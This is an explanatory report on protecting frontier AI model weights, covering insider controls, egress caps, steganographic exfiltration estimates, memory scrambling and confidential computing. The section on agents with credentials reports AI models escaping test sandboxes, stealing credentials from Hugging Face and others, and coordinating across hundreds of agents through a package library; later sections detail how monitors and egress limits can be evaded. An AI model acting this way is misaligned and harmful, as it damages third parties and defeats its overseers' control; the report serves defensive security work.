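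Those signs are not very specific. The NIST guidance behind the draft cites compelling evidence that visible behaviour, such as lasting resentment or conflict with colleagues, often comes before certain insider crimes, but most resentful employees never steal anything. In a hypothetical company of 2,000 people with one thief, a screening method that catches 80% of thieves and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else would flag about 40 innocent people and probably the thief. The company could reasonably look more closely at all of them, but it could not fairly dismiss them. NIST also notes that using personnel records like this could raise significant privacy concerns, and recommends including lawyers on the team.

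At the highest levels, the restrictions affect employees' lives. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that protecting research secrets from the most capable states could require isolated facilities and limits on remote work, travel and communication. They wrote about research secrets rather than weights, but a developer protecting both would impose these limits on many of the same people.

### AI agents that hold credentials

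Developers also give AI agents credentials to read code, start jobs and query internal systems, which makes the agents insiders, just like employees with the same access. Some controls designed for people suit agents well. For example, a developer can limit an agent to one system for one hour more easily than it can limit an employee, and without the inconvenience this would cause the employee. Interviews and the threat of prosecution have no equivalent for agents, so the developer has to rely on tests of the model's behaviour, which are much less well established than background checks.

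In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models used a previously unknown flaw to escape their sandbox, a closed environment where they were taking a cyber test. They had worked out that the answers were probably on Hugging Face and broke into its systems to get them, as BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) explains. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents stole internal credentials from Hugging Face and copied several private code repositories.

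Agents also gained administrator access to internal systems at OpenAI. This is the most worrying part for weight security, although the published accounts describe stolen credentials and code, not weights. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that the agents had turned an internal library of software packages into a message board. If agents can share what they find, limiting each agent's rights is not enough, because the group has the combined access of all its members.

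Anthropic's incidents were less elaborate. Its Claude models took 141,006 cyber tests that should have run without an internet connection, but an error left a handful of the tests connected. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson report in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* that Claude took infrastructure credentials and a database from one organisation and used malicious software to steal credentials from another. The earliest of these breaches happened in April, but Anthropic found them only in late July, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to check its records.

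In August, OpenAI said that it now required stronger sandboxes for code written by models and had designed its network controls so that one compromised job or service could not by itself open a path to the internet. On 20 September, a model in training found such a path through a single configuration error in the system that looks up internet addresses. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. The design principle was sound, but OpenAI had not yet applied it everywhere.

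More changes followed during the autumn:

- OpenAI now trains its frontier models with no live internet access, inside sandboxes, virtual machines and a network perimeter that cuts off the whole cluster, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The models use stored copies of web pages instead.
- Its guidelines for training recommend keeping records of what agents do in write-once storage, so that nobody can alter them later, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports.
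- A system called Control Room gives each research job an identity number and checks it whenever the job asks a model for output. OpenAI can cancel a job's permission, and output stops within 35 seconds, writes Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*. If Control Room itself fails, it refuses every request.

Control Room in effect gives AI agents a right that can be revoked. The check runs where the model runs, so researchers cannot weaken it by changing their own code. But the 35-second delay is still long enough for an agent to send a stolen password. OpenAI says it is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

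These controls are strictest during training and looser for the agents with the broadest access inside the company. Once employees use a model for their daily work, it may have access to the wider internet, Slack, code and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. At that stage, OpenAI relies more on the model's training and on live monitoring to prevent leaks.

Anthropic's reported response is narrower. It began restricting its newest models' access to the open internet about two weeks before OpenAI announced its own ban in October, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026). This limits where a misbehaving agent can send data, but does not address which credentials it can use inside the company.

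OpenAI says the new security requirements have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". In August, many jobs were still waiting to move to the new environments, and the company estimated that monitoring raised the computing cost of the model use it covered by roughly 20%. Cutting a data centre off completely would be a greater burden. The former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler told *Fortune* that teams would practically have to move to the data centres, and he doubted that the benefit would justify the burden for a company acting alone.

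In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts what the field should work on. Better permission systems for agents came third in importance, and studying how AI systems might attack the infrastructure that hosts them came fifth in cost-effectiveness. Some of the authors disclose that they work for companies that sell related services. One of these companies, Irregular, made the configuration error that gave a Meta model internet access during a test, according to a Meta spokesperson quoted by Tom's Guide.

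### Capping what can leave

An egress limit caps how much data may leave a protected system in a given time. It works whatever method the thief uses, so it still holds if the other controls in this section, which each block particular attacks, all fail. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes from it over the network.

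The cap on outgoing data is useful because a model's weights are much larger than its answers. A page of 500 English words takes about 3 kilobytes. A 2-terabyte model is as large as about 670 million such pages, so a limit that a few researchers would never notice could delay a thief for months. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the cap, so that an intruder who controls all the software still cannot raise it.

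Users will complain if the cap is too tight, but developers can fit more useful work under it in several ways. They can remove the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves, or do data-heavy work inside the protected area and release only the result. They can also compress text, which compresses much better than weights do. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests a layered design in which the most capable model only answers very short questions from a weaker model outside, and the weaker model writes the full reply, so stronger models could have stricter caps.

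### A model of a slow theft

Compression also helps the thief, who can shrink the weights before sending them. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple mathematical model to estimate how much. It assumes the attacker has broken into a server that answers customers and can read the unencrypted weights, but has no physical access. The defender inspects outgoing traffic and would notice anything that did not look like a normal answer. The attacker therefore opens many fake customer accounts and uses steganography, hiding pieces of the weights inside normal-looking answers sent to those accounts.

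The time the theft takes, in days, is

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

where M is the size of the model in bits, c is the fraction of that size left after compression, E is the number of bits each user receives per day, N is the number of accounts the attacker uses daily, and s is the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. If the defender has a fixed chance p of noticing the attack on any day, the attacker finishes unseen with probability (1 − p)^T.

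Brown and colleagues chose values for a theft of GPT-4, which they assume has 1.8 trillion parameters and therefore 3.6 terabytes of weights. They allow up to 200,000 fake accounts and hidden data in up to a tenth of each answer. With both at their maximum, the formula gives the following times.

| What each user receives per day | Full-size weights | Shrunk to 1/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
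| Text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, one image and 30 minutes of voice | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

If the daily chance of detection is 0.1%, as Brown and colleagues assume, the text-only thief succeeds in stealing full-size weights about 0.2% of the time and compressed ones 83% of the time. These inputs favour the attacker. With 2,000 fake accounts instead of 200,000, every theft in the table would take a hundred times as long.

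The type of output affects the risk of weight theft even more than compression does. A developer can reduce this risk by running the language model on dedicated servers, letting only text leave them, and producing images and speech elsewhere. A thief could then use only the small text channel to take the weights out, however much video customers watch.

### How far the weights shrink

Experiments show that a thief can compress model weights much more than a company normally would for its own use. The company needs the compressed model to run quickly, while the thief can take time to repair it afterwards. Brown and colleagues report compressing a model with 1.5 billion parameters roughly 16-fold, which lowered its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, by 1.6 percentage points. The repair used about 0.01% as much text as the model's original training.

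The evidence is weaker for larger models. A 7-billion-parameter version fell from 70.5% to 48.5% on the same test at a little over tenfold compression, although it got a much smaller repair budget. The paper's abstract mentions compression of up to 100-fold, and the paper suggests that 160-fold may be possible for a 70-billion-parameter model. That estimate is based on how closely the compressed weights match the originals, without full tests of what the model could still do. These results do not prove that a thief could shrink a frontier model 32-fold and keep its best cyber skills, but it would be just as unwise to set a cap on the assumption that weights cannot shrink at all.

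Brown and colleagues also tested three defences. One trains the model to make its weights harder to compress, but the difficulty rose by only 3–10%, so a theft that would have taken 100 days would take perhaps 110. Another regularly rearranges the weights, without changing what the model does, so that fragments stolen on different days should not fit together. The researchers could undo this for a single layer with little computation, but recovering the whole model was much harder.

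The researchers prefer the third defence, forensic watermarking, which hides a mark in each copy of the weights to record when and where that copy was in use. Adding the mark took a tenth of a second on one chip, and the researchers could still read it perfectly after further training. They did not test whether a thief could deliberately remove it. A watermark cannot prevent a theft, but a developer could use it to identify which data centre the stolen copy came from.

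### An illustrative theft

Compressing the weights before sending them out leaves less time to detect the theft. In an invented example, a model takes up 2 terabytes and a thief can send out 100 kilobytes a second. Copying the whole model would take 20 million seconds, or about 231 days. If the thief first compressed the weights tenfold, it would take about 23 days.

Now suppose that the defender has a 5% chance of noticing the theft on any given day. The thief stays unseen for 231 days with probability 0.95^231, or about 0.000007, and for 23 days with probability 0.31. Shrinking the file tenfold has turned a hopeless plan into one that works almost a third of the time. The result depends heavily on the 5%, though, as the chances of staying unseen at other detection rates show:

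| Daily chance of detection | Full size, 231 days | Shrunk tenfold, 23 days |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.000007 | 0.31 |
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| 0.1% | 0.79 | 0.98 |

At 0.1% a day, the rate Brown and colleagues used, the cap gives little protection even if the thief doesn't compress the weights. A cap slows the theft, which only helps if the developer is good at noticing intruders.

### Where the assumptions fail

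The example assumes that the cap covers every way out, but an employee could carry the weights out on a disk, or someone could steal a second copy from a building with no cap. Even network routes are easy to miss. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI kept a few connections open for metrics, logging and authentication, and had AI agents attack them. The agents found weaknesses in almost every connection that allowed limited internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

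It also assumes that 100 kilobytes a second is a realistic limit. That rate allows 8.6 gigabytes a day, enough to send ten pages of text to each of about 288,000 people. A service with 100 million such users sends out 3 terabytes a day, more than the whole model in the example. A low cap is therefore practical for a laboratory's internal research, which is the use the SL5 draft is written for, but much less practical for a popular public service. Thiergart and colleagues say that other controls are necessary if the outputs are not substantially smaller than the model.

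A fixed daily chance of detection is the least realistic assumption. It treats each day as independent, but in practice a monitoring system either can detect a particular technique or cannot. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the defender's tools cannot detect the thief's technique, and otherwise a 5% chance of detection each day. The thief then completes the 231-day theft about half the time, rather than the seven times in a million that a fixed 5% daily chance would give. Several different kinds of monitoring help more than one very sensitive kind, because a single technique is less likely to evade all of them.

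Detection times for breaches by AI agents have varied widely. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the September breach within 15 minutes, and a person was reviewing it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But Anthropic's earliest breach stayed hidden for at least 80 days. If Anthropic had had a 5% chance of finding it each day, the chance of missing it for that long would have been less than 2%. Neither case involved a careful human thief, who would probably be harder to notice than a model trying to pass a test.

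Someone also has to act on the alert before the theft is complete. For this reason, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) distinguish thefts by speed in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. An attacker who controls 10,000 servers and takes a ten-thousandth of the weights from each may finish before anybody can respond. If the theft takes days or weeks, the response team has a chance to stop it. If it takes years, the model may no longer be worth having by the time the attacker has all the weights.

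### Weights hidden in answers

If a public service cannot have a very low cap, its developer can try to reduce s, the share of each answer that a thief can use. Rinberg and colleagues do this by checking whether the model produced the answer. A language model chooses each token partly at random, but the random numbers come from a starting value called a seed, so the same model with the same prompt and seed should produce nearly the same text. A separate, trusted server can therefore repeat the calculation and compare the results. An intruder who hides data in an answer has to change some of the tokens, and the comparison reveals those changes.

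Chips round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next, so the match is never perfect. The checker has to tolerate small deviations, and a careful attacker can hide data in them. On an open model with 30 billion parameters, the method left the attacker less than 0.5% of the channel. At that rate, stealing a 1-terabyte model would take more than 200 days on a service where it would otherwise take about a day. Checking a finished answer also takes less computing time than writing one, because the server can process all its tokens at once. The method fails if the attacker also controls the checking server.

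*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) makes the checks more practical by testing the evidence after every response, for as long as the service runs, while keeping the total chance of a false alarm below a chosen level. In its tests, some attackers who knew the seed and sent only a few hundredths of a bit per token escaped detection for 250 responses. At 0.03 bits per token, a thief would need over 500 trillion tokens to send 2 terabytes, but only about 8,500 to send a 256-bit encryption key. Checking answers can therefore protect something as large as the weights but still miss a leak of the key that decrypts a stolen copy of them.

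### Scrambling the weights in memory

A thief may also avoid the network and read the weights from the chips that run the model. This is a particular concern in a rented data centre, where the developer controls the software but not the building or the neighbouring machines. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes a program that makes weights stolen this way hard to use. The attacker in the paper is outside the developer's own software, and could be another customer's computer in the same data centre, a graphics chip (GPU) on the same internal network, or somebody who attaches a device to the bus, the link between a server's processor and its GPUs. All three can capture raw data but have no record of which part of the model each piece belongs to.

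Standard software loads a model's layers in order and stores them in long unbroken stretches of memory, so an attacker can infer the model's structure from the layout. CloakLM obscures the layout by filling the bus's unused capacity with meaningless traffic, loading the layers in random order, and scattering the weights across GPU memory in small blocks. The developer's software keeps a map so that it can still find the weights.

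In a model with 8 billion parameters, CloakLM reduced the share of memory stored in unbroken stretches from 91% to 2%. The researchers reassembled up to 11 gigabytes of weights from a memory copy in about eight hours without CloakLM, but could not reassemble 64 megabytes in the same time with it. CloakLM also increased the time needed to copy 48 gigabytes over the bus from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes.

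CloakLM adds little overhead. Loading a model takes about 1.1 seconds longer per gigabyte, and scattering the weights takes around 1.5 seconds per GPU. Jain and colleagues measured no slowdown in normal answers as long as the program rearranged the memory only about once every thousand steps. Researchers would notice almost no difference, which makes CloakLM far easier to adopt than an enclave.

The security results are more limited than the performance results. The researchers simulated the attack in software instead of tapping a real bus, and they tested it on a small image classifier. They used existing attacks, but a thief who knew about CloakLM would design a new one. The trial also lasted only eight hours, while someone who has copied the scrambled memory can work on it for months. Jain and colleagues aimed to make reconstruction more expensive than training an equivalent model, but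 their experiments do not measure that. The researchers present CloakLM as a way to raise the attacker's costs, and as an addition to hardware isolation rather than a replacement for it.

CloakLM also gives no protection against an attacker who controls the server that runs the model, because that server holds the map. An egress limit would slow down this attacker, who is the one in Brown and colleagues' calculation, but it would not stop a data-centre technician from recording the bus and taking the recording home.

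## Confidential computing for weights and prompts

Confidential computing is meant to stop an attacker who controls the server, which CloakLM cannot do. It uses special hardware to process the weights and customers' prompts in an area that even the machine's administrator should not be able to read.

### Encryption at rest, in transit and in use

Developers routinely encrypt weights at rest (on a disk) and in transit (over a network), so someone who steals the disk or taps the cable cannot read them without the key. Protecting data in use is harder. To calculate an answer, a chip multiplies the weights by numbers derived from the prompt, so the server must decrypt both first. Anyone who controls an ordinary server can then copy them from its memory.

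Homomorphic encryption, a way of calculating on data without decrypting it, would avoid the problem. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) judges it too immature for AI at the necessary scale and speed. (Pattern Labs is the security company now called Irregular.)

The practical alternative is a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area that the hardware creates inside a computer. The processor encrypts whatever the TEE puts in main memory, decrypts it only inside the chip, and blocks even the operating system from reading it. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, the two main versions for servers, each isolate a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others. AI models run mostly on GPUs, so the TEE has to include them too. NVIDIA's recent GPUs can encrypt their link to the processor and switch off the debugging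 functions that an administrator could use to look inside.

### One request, step by step

Before the service starts, the developer encrypts the weights and gives the key to a key management system, a service that releases keys only under set rules. The encrypted files can then stay in ordinary cloud storage. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's reference design, a request goes like this:

1. The hardware measures the software. As the TEE starts, the processor calculates a hash of the program, a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the program at all.
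2. The TEE creates a fresh pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware signs a report that contains the fingerprint and the public key. The secret it signs with sits inside the chip, and a certificate links it to the chip's manufacturer.
3. The key management system checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the approved one. If they match, it encrypts the key to the weights with the TEE's public key and sends it over.
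4. The TEE decrypts the weights inside the isolated area.
5. The customer's device makes its own check of the report and encrypts the prompt so that only this TEE can read it.
6. The model calculates the answer. The TEE encrypts it for the customer and passes it out through the operator's software, which cannot read it.

Steps 2 and 3 are the attestation. The signed report must include the public key, because otherwise an attacker could show a genuine report from one machine and have the secrets sent to another.

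### Two things to hide

Pattern Labs and Anthropic separate two aims: hiding customers' prompts and answers from whoever runs the machines, and hiding the weights. A system can do either without the other. For example, in a simpler version of the design above, the cloud provider's ordinary servers decrypt each prompt before passing it to the TEE. This leaves the weights equally safe but lets the provider read every conversation.

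When a developer rents machines from a cloud company, the same design protects both the model weights and customers' prompts, because both must be hidden from the cloud company. The developer and its customers both benefit from a small program that only loads and runs the model, and both want to know that the finished program matches the source code they reviewed. If the build process is fully reproducible, each party can check this by compiling the code and comparing the results.

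Weights and prompts may need to be protected from different adversaries. A customer may want to keep prompts from the developer as well as from the cloud company, and even a TEE that hides the weights perfectly won't keep prompts from the developer if the developer's own program records them. When a bank runs a closed model on its own servers, the prompts never leave the bank, so the developer only needs to hide the weights from the bank. At SL4 and above, a developer may also want to keep the weights from its own staff, starting when training begins.

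Protecting weights and keeping prompts private also conflict when answers need to be inspected. Rinberg and colleagues developed a method that finds weights hidden in answers by repeating a calculation, which requires both the prompt and the answer. If nobody outside the TEE may read those, the checking server needs its own TEE. Misuse monitoring has the same difficulty, which a later section covers.

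Customers also want to read the program that handles their data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a general loader that contains no secrets, so that the developer can publish it safely. But publishing the software that runs a large model cheaply can reveal know-how that a competitor would want.

### Private Processing for WhatsApp

Meta runs a system of this kind for WhatsApp, where end-to-end encryption means that only the people in a chat can read its messages. Summarising unread messages on a server would normally break that guarantee. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025, last revised 20 October 2026) describes how the company runs the models in TEEs on AMD processors and NVIDIA H100 GPUs. Meta owns both the models and the servers, so the system is meant to hide users' data from Meta rather than to hide the weights.

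The app first obtains an anonymous credential, which proves that a request comes from a real WhatsApp user without revealing which one. It then connects through a relay run by another company, Fastly, which hides the user's internet address while Meta's systems choose a machine. This makes it hard for Meta, or an intruder at Meta, to send a chosen person's messages to a tampered machine. Once a machine is chosen, some features connect directly, and Meta may then see the address.

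Before sending any messages, the app checks the attestation report. It also checks that Cloudflare, a third company, has signed an entry for the same software in a log. To run altered software, Meta would therefore have to record its fingerprint where outsiders can find it. Different people can check different parts of the system:

| Who | What they can check |
|---|---|
| The WhatsApp app | That the chip is genuine, the software is in the log and still approved, and the encrypted connection ends inside the TEE |
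| Users | A report, if they have switched reports on, of what the app sent, what came back and which software handled it |
| Eligible researchers | The programs themselves, the list of withdrawn versions and the list of authorised machines |
| Nobody outside Meta | The content of the models and of the system prompts, the standing instructions that Meta gives them |

Users still have to trust several companies. They rely on AMD and NVIDIA to build sound chips and guard their signing keys, and Meta treats collusion with its hardware vendors as out of scope. They rely on Cloudflare to keep the log honestly, because the log lacks the mathematical structure that would let outsiders prove nobody had rewritten it. They also rely on Fastly not to tell Meta who sent a request. Most users have to trust Meta as well, because it writes the app that checks its own system.

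Researchers cannot always inspect the software while it is in use. When an update contains a security fix that a supplier disclosed to Meta in confidence, Meta may withhold that update from researchers, typically for up to 90 days.

Some data leaves the TEE by design. If a question needs current information, the model writes a web search query, which goes unencrypted to Meta and then to a search company. Meta doesn't attach the user's identity to queries, limits each one to 100 characters and allows five per prompt. Users can see the queries and turn web search off.

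### Physical attacks

In October 2025, researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on trusted execution environments (TEEs), weeks after others had published two other attacks on TEEs (The Hacker News, 2025). *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that sits between a server's memory and its processor and records the encrypted traffic. The device cost less than $1,000, while earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000.

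They did not have to break the encryption itself, because server chips encrypt memory deterministically. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result, so an observer can tell when data repeats and work out a secret from enough repetitions. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces another 2025 attack, Battering RAM, to the same cause and says a fix requires hardware changes. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it could not correct existing chips with an update.

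The researchers extracted an Intel attestation key from a fully updated machine. With this key they could sign reports for TEEs that did not exist. They also ran GPU jobs with no protection while passing NVIDIA's attestation. A thief could use a forged report at step 3 to get the key to the weights from a key management system that trusts any genuine Intel signature. The machine the thief tampers with could be in a garage, far from the developer's data centre.

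Chuang and colleagues therefore suggest releasing secrets only to processors known to be in secure buildings. Meta's list of authorised machines could serve this purpose. *TEE Anchor* adds that the attacks require someone to install a device in the server, which is much harder in a guarded data centre. Guarding the data centre helps against outsiders, but not against a cloud company or one of its technicians trying to take the weights.

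Intel and AMD say their TEEs aren't meant to protect against such attacks, but marketing often overstates the protection. RAND's short guide *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* repeats one company's claim that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access". The 2025 attacks contradict this claim for the main server products.

### Attacks through software

An attack that needs no physical access is worse than one that does, because a TEE is supposed to protect against a hostile administrator. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, demonstrated such an attack on EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP. With control of the server's ordinary software and firmware, they extracted the root secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys. An attacker with this secret can forge an attestation report that shows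 any firmware version, including the newest.

AMD said it did not need to act because the attack starts from a flaw it had already disclosed. That offers little reassurance to anyone relying on these chips, since the forged reports show the firmware as up to date. However, the finding covers only one generation, and a developer can refuse to release keys to chips of that generation.

Secrets can also leak indirectly through side channels such as timing, memory access patterns or power use. AMD does not promise protection against some of the best-known ones. It has added a feature that hides encrypted memory from the server's administrator, but Chuang and colleagues got round it by physically reading the memory traffic.

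Meta acknowledges that the H100 GPU does not encrypt its own memory, or the links between GPUs when a model runs on several. It considers both hard to tap because they are fast, and says no equipment for tapping the links is on sale. TEE.fail is a reason for caution, since people had also thought tapping server memory was expensive. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs do encrypt the links, but on one Blackwell system that *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) examines, the operator still runs the software that manages the network between the GPUs.

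### Mistakes and suppliers

Even with flawless chips, a developer can build the rest of the system insecurely. Many cloud companies offer a key management system, which is the most convenient choice, but an intruder who takes over the developer's administrator account there can change the rules and request the key without attacking the TEE. Running the key system on the developer's own machines avoids this, but the developer then has to build it securely. A third option is to create the key inside a TEE and never let it leave, which RAND's benchmarks for SL4 and SL5 call for, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic.

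Old software is another danger. If the developer fixes a serious bug in its TEE program but forgets to set the key management system to reject the old version's fingerprint, an attacker can start the old version, pass attestation, receive the key and use the bug to read the weights. Meta guards against this with expiry dates and a list of withdrawn versions that it publishes every three hours.

An attacker can also get in earlier, through a supplier. Malicious code added to a compiler or software library ends up inside the TEE with the decrypted weights. Reproducible builds help with this only if the people comparing results don't all use the same corrupted tools. Someone who obtains a chipmaker's signing keys can forge attestation for its products, and customers can do almost nothing about that.

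### The cost in speed

Confidential computing used to slow AI down noticeably, especially when a job moved a lot of data between chips. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, compared the same jobs on one server with the protection switched on and off. The main results were:

| Job | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Answering requests, well configured | 1–3% |
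| Answering requests, standard software settings | 30–40% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

Most of the avoidable delay comes from sending the GPU many small instructions, each of which takes longer over an encrypted channel. Software that bundles the instructions removes most of this delay. A service that needs 10,000 GPUs would need about 300 more at a 3% slowdown and more than 5,000 more at 35%, so whether the protection is affordable depends on the configuration.

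Asad and Grunseid work for a confidential computing company, and they measured only one server with eight GPUs. They did not test traffic between servers, which the largest models may need. But they compared like with like, and their figures show that overhead is a weak excuse for leaving the protection off when a model fits on one server.

### The French agency's position

The French national cybersecurity agency's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (ANSSI, 2025) recommends that cloud customers turn on confidential computing where they can, because it makes some attacks harder, such as spying by another customer on the same machine. The paper also says that the technology is not secure enough against a targeted attack by a hostile administrator. It advises customers who fear such an attack to choose a provider they trust or use their own hardware in a building they control.

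Part of the reason is that these protections have a record of being broken that goes back about ten years, and part is how attestation works. The hardware measures only the first piece of software that starts, so each piece must then check the next before running it. ANSSI found that no cloud company let customers verify the whole chain for a confidential virtual machine, often because the company supplies the first piece and does not let customers review it. A dishonest administrator could insert code at any step that goes unchecked.

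ANSSI is even more sceptical of "confidential services" that a provider runs for many customers, and writes that users can never meaningfully attest them. Meta's Private Processing is a partial counterexample, since the app checks an attestation report and researchers can get the programs. But ANSSI is right that the provider still controls such a service, and Meta keeps the models and their instructions private.

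A commercial TEE is a useful extra layer for protecting model weights at SL3, but is not enough for SL4 by itself. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that RAND's top two levels, SL4 and SL5, require TEEs with protection against physical attack, which Intel and AMD do not claim to offer. Guards, locked cages and control over who touches the servers have to provide that protection, and in a rented data centre the landlord controls these measures.

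### Secure weight modules

The July 2026 research agenda by Gekker and colleagues proposes a "secure weight module", a sealed device that would store the weights and do all the calculation on them itself. Prompts would go in and answers would come out, but the hardware would have no instruction for reading the weights. The agenda's participants ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among all AI security priorities and the secure weight module eighth.

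A TEE runs on a general-purpose chip and relies on dozens of components, and a flaw in any of them may expose the weights. A secure weight module would have no operating system, no drivers and no general-purpose instructions. The chip would keep the weights in a separate section of memory, and fixed circuits would prevent them from reaching the section that holds inputs and outputs. Designers might be able to prove mathematically that such a simple device works as intended, which is probably impossible for an ordinary GPU. The casing would detect tampering and erase the device's secrets. Banks already protect encryption keys with devices that work this way, but those devices do far simpler calculations.

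Nobody has built such a module for a frontier model. Companies in the field estimate that tamper resistance against a state will take 18 months to four years to develop, and Gekker and colleagues expect the complete module to be several years away. They suggest aiming for a slowdown of less than 10%. Repairs and updates are also a problem, because attackers could use any route for changing the device's software.

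Even a perfectly secure module would not prevent distillation, which is training another model to imitate the first one's answers. The module could reveal less by withholding the model's reasoning and the probabilities behind each word, but it would still have to release useful answers, and someone could train on those.

### Approved code that does the wrong thing

Even when a TEE keeps prompts hidden from the cloud company, the developer may be able to read them. Suppose that the chips are flawless, nobody can tap the memory and every attestation check succeeds, but the approved program in the TEE copies each prompt to a diagnostic file and sends it to the developer every night. The program still passes the check on the customer's device, because its fingerprint matches the approved one.

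The weights face the same problem. If the program has a bug in how it reads prompts, an outsider might use a crafted prompt to take control inside the TEE and send the decrypted weights out through the normal response channel. Attestation would not reveal this, because the hardware took the fingerprint when the program started. An egress limit would at least slow the theft.

Attestation shows which code is running, but someone still has to read that code and judge whether it is good. This is much easier when the code is short and the developer publishes it. For example, the hardware measures Meta's filters for diagnostic logs along with the rest of the software, so a researcher can check what the filters let through.

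Reading the code helps less when a model makes the decisions. In Private Processing, a model decides what to put in a web search, and five queries of 100 characters are enough to summarise a private conversation. Meta says it built the model and its instructions to include as little as possible in these queries. Outsiders can't inspect the model or its instructions, so they have to judge its behaviour from the queries that users choose to share.

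## How well developers protect their weights today

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below SL3, the level meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders but not capable states.

### The December ratings

Protothema, a Greek news site, attributes the ratings to two unnamed people familiar with the matter. The assessments are unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell who made them, how recent they are or which systems they cover. Reuters could not verify the story, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

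Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, said they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3" (Free Press Journal, 2026). A company slightly below SL3 may be strong against gangs and weak against insiders, or the reverse, and nobody has said which is true of these two companies.

In their reported replies, neither company disputed the rating. Anthropic said that countering advanced state-backed threats needed more investment, and that protecting the most powerful models was a national security matter that required government and industry to cooperate. OpenAI said that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools.

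### What the developers say and promise

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had already acknowledged in August that the company's security was not enough against sophisticated insiders or government-backed hackers using advanced techniques, according to Free Press Journal. Anthropic added that no leading developer had reached the necessary level. The admission is stronger evidence than the anonymous ratings, because a company that sells access to its models has good reasons not to make it.

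In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for which safeguards each model needs, did not require its security to stop sophisticated insiders. It defined them to include people with lasting access to systems that process the weights. Critics thought this could cover hundreds of people, some of them at other companies. RAND includes insider threats at SL3, so a developer can meet its own standard without meeting RAND's.

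On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off training its next model from November to January, partly to protect its weights better. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company has also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, is replacing outside software with its own, and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Finding that many shows that Anthropic is looking hard, but nobody can convert the number into a security level without knowing how serious the issues were or how many remain.

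OpenAI has mostly described its security measures rather than claiming a security level. Some of the measures predate the incidents of 2026. Babel's *FT* summarises a Financial Times account from July 2025, when OpenAI was reacting to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer it accused of copying its models. By then OpenAI kept much of its technology on systems with no internet connection, checked fingerprints at the doors of some rooms and blocked all internet connections it had not specifically approved. It had also limited who knew about new projects. Staff working on the model o1, code-named Strawberry, had to check that a colleague belonged to the project before discussing it in a shared office.

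The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommend roughly SL2 on RAND's scale for models that cross its first threshold for cyber risk, SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. Outsiders can't tell from these recommendations whether the company's defences meet them. SL2 also looks low for a model that can do what GPT-6 Astra did in AISI's range, since RAND does not expect an SL2 system to stop a crime syndicate.

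Earlier outside estimates were similar. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from earlier in 2026, judged the frontier companies' security "broadly equivalent" to SL3. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, called America's approach to securing advanced AI dangerously inadequate and its leading research critically vulnerable to theft. These writers were judging from outside, so their agreement only modestly supports the December ratings.

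### The record of thefts

The best-known leaks of model weights came from people who already held them legitimately, so nobody had to break into the developer's systems. In March 2023, somebody posted Meta's first LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024, the French developer Mistral said that an employee of an early customer had leaked a version of one of its older models.

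By the end of 2025, nobody had publicly confirmed the theft of a leading closed model's weights from its developer. Intruders and researchers had reached things close to them, though:

- In 2023, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*.
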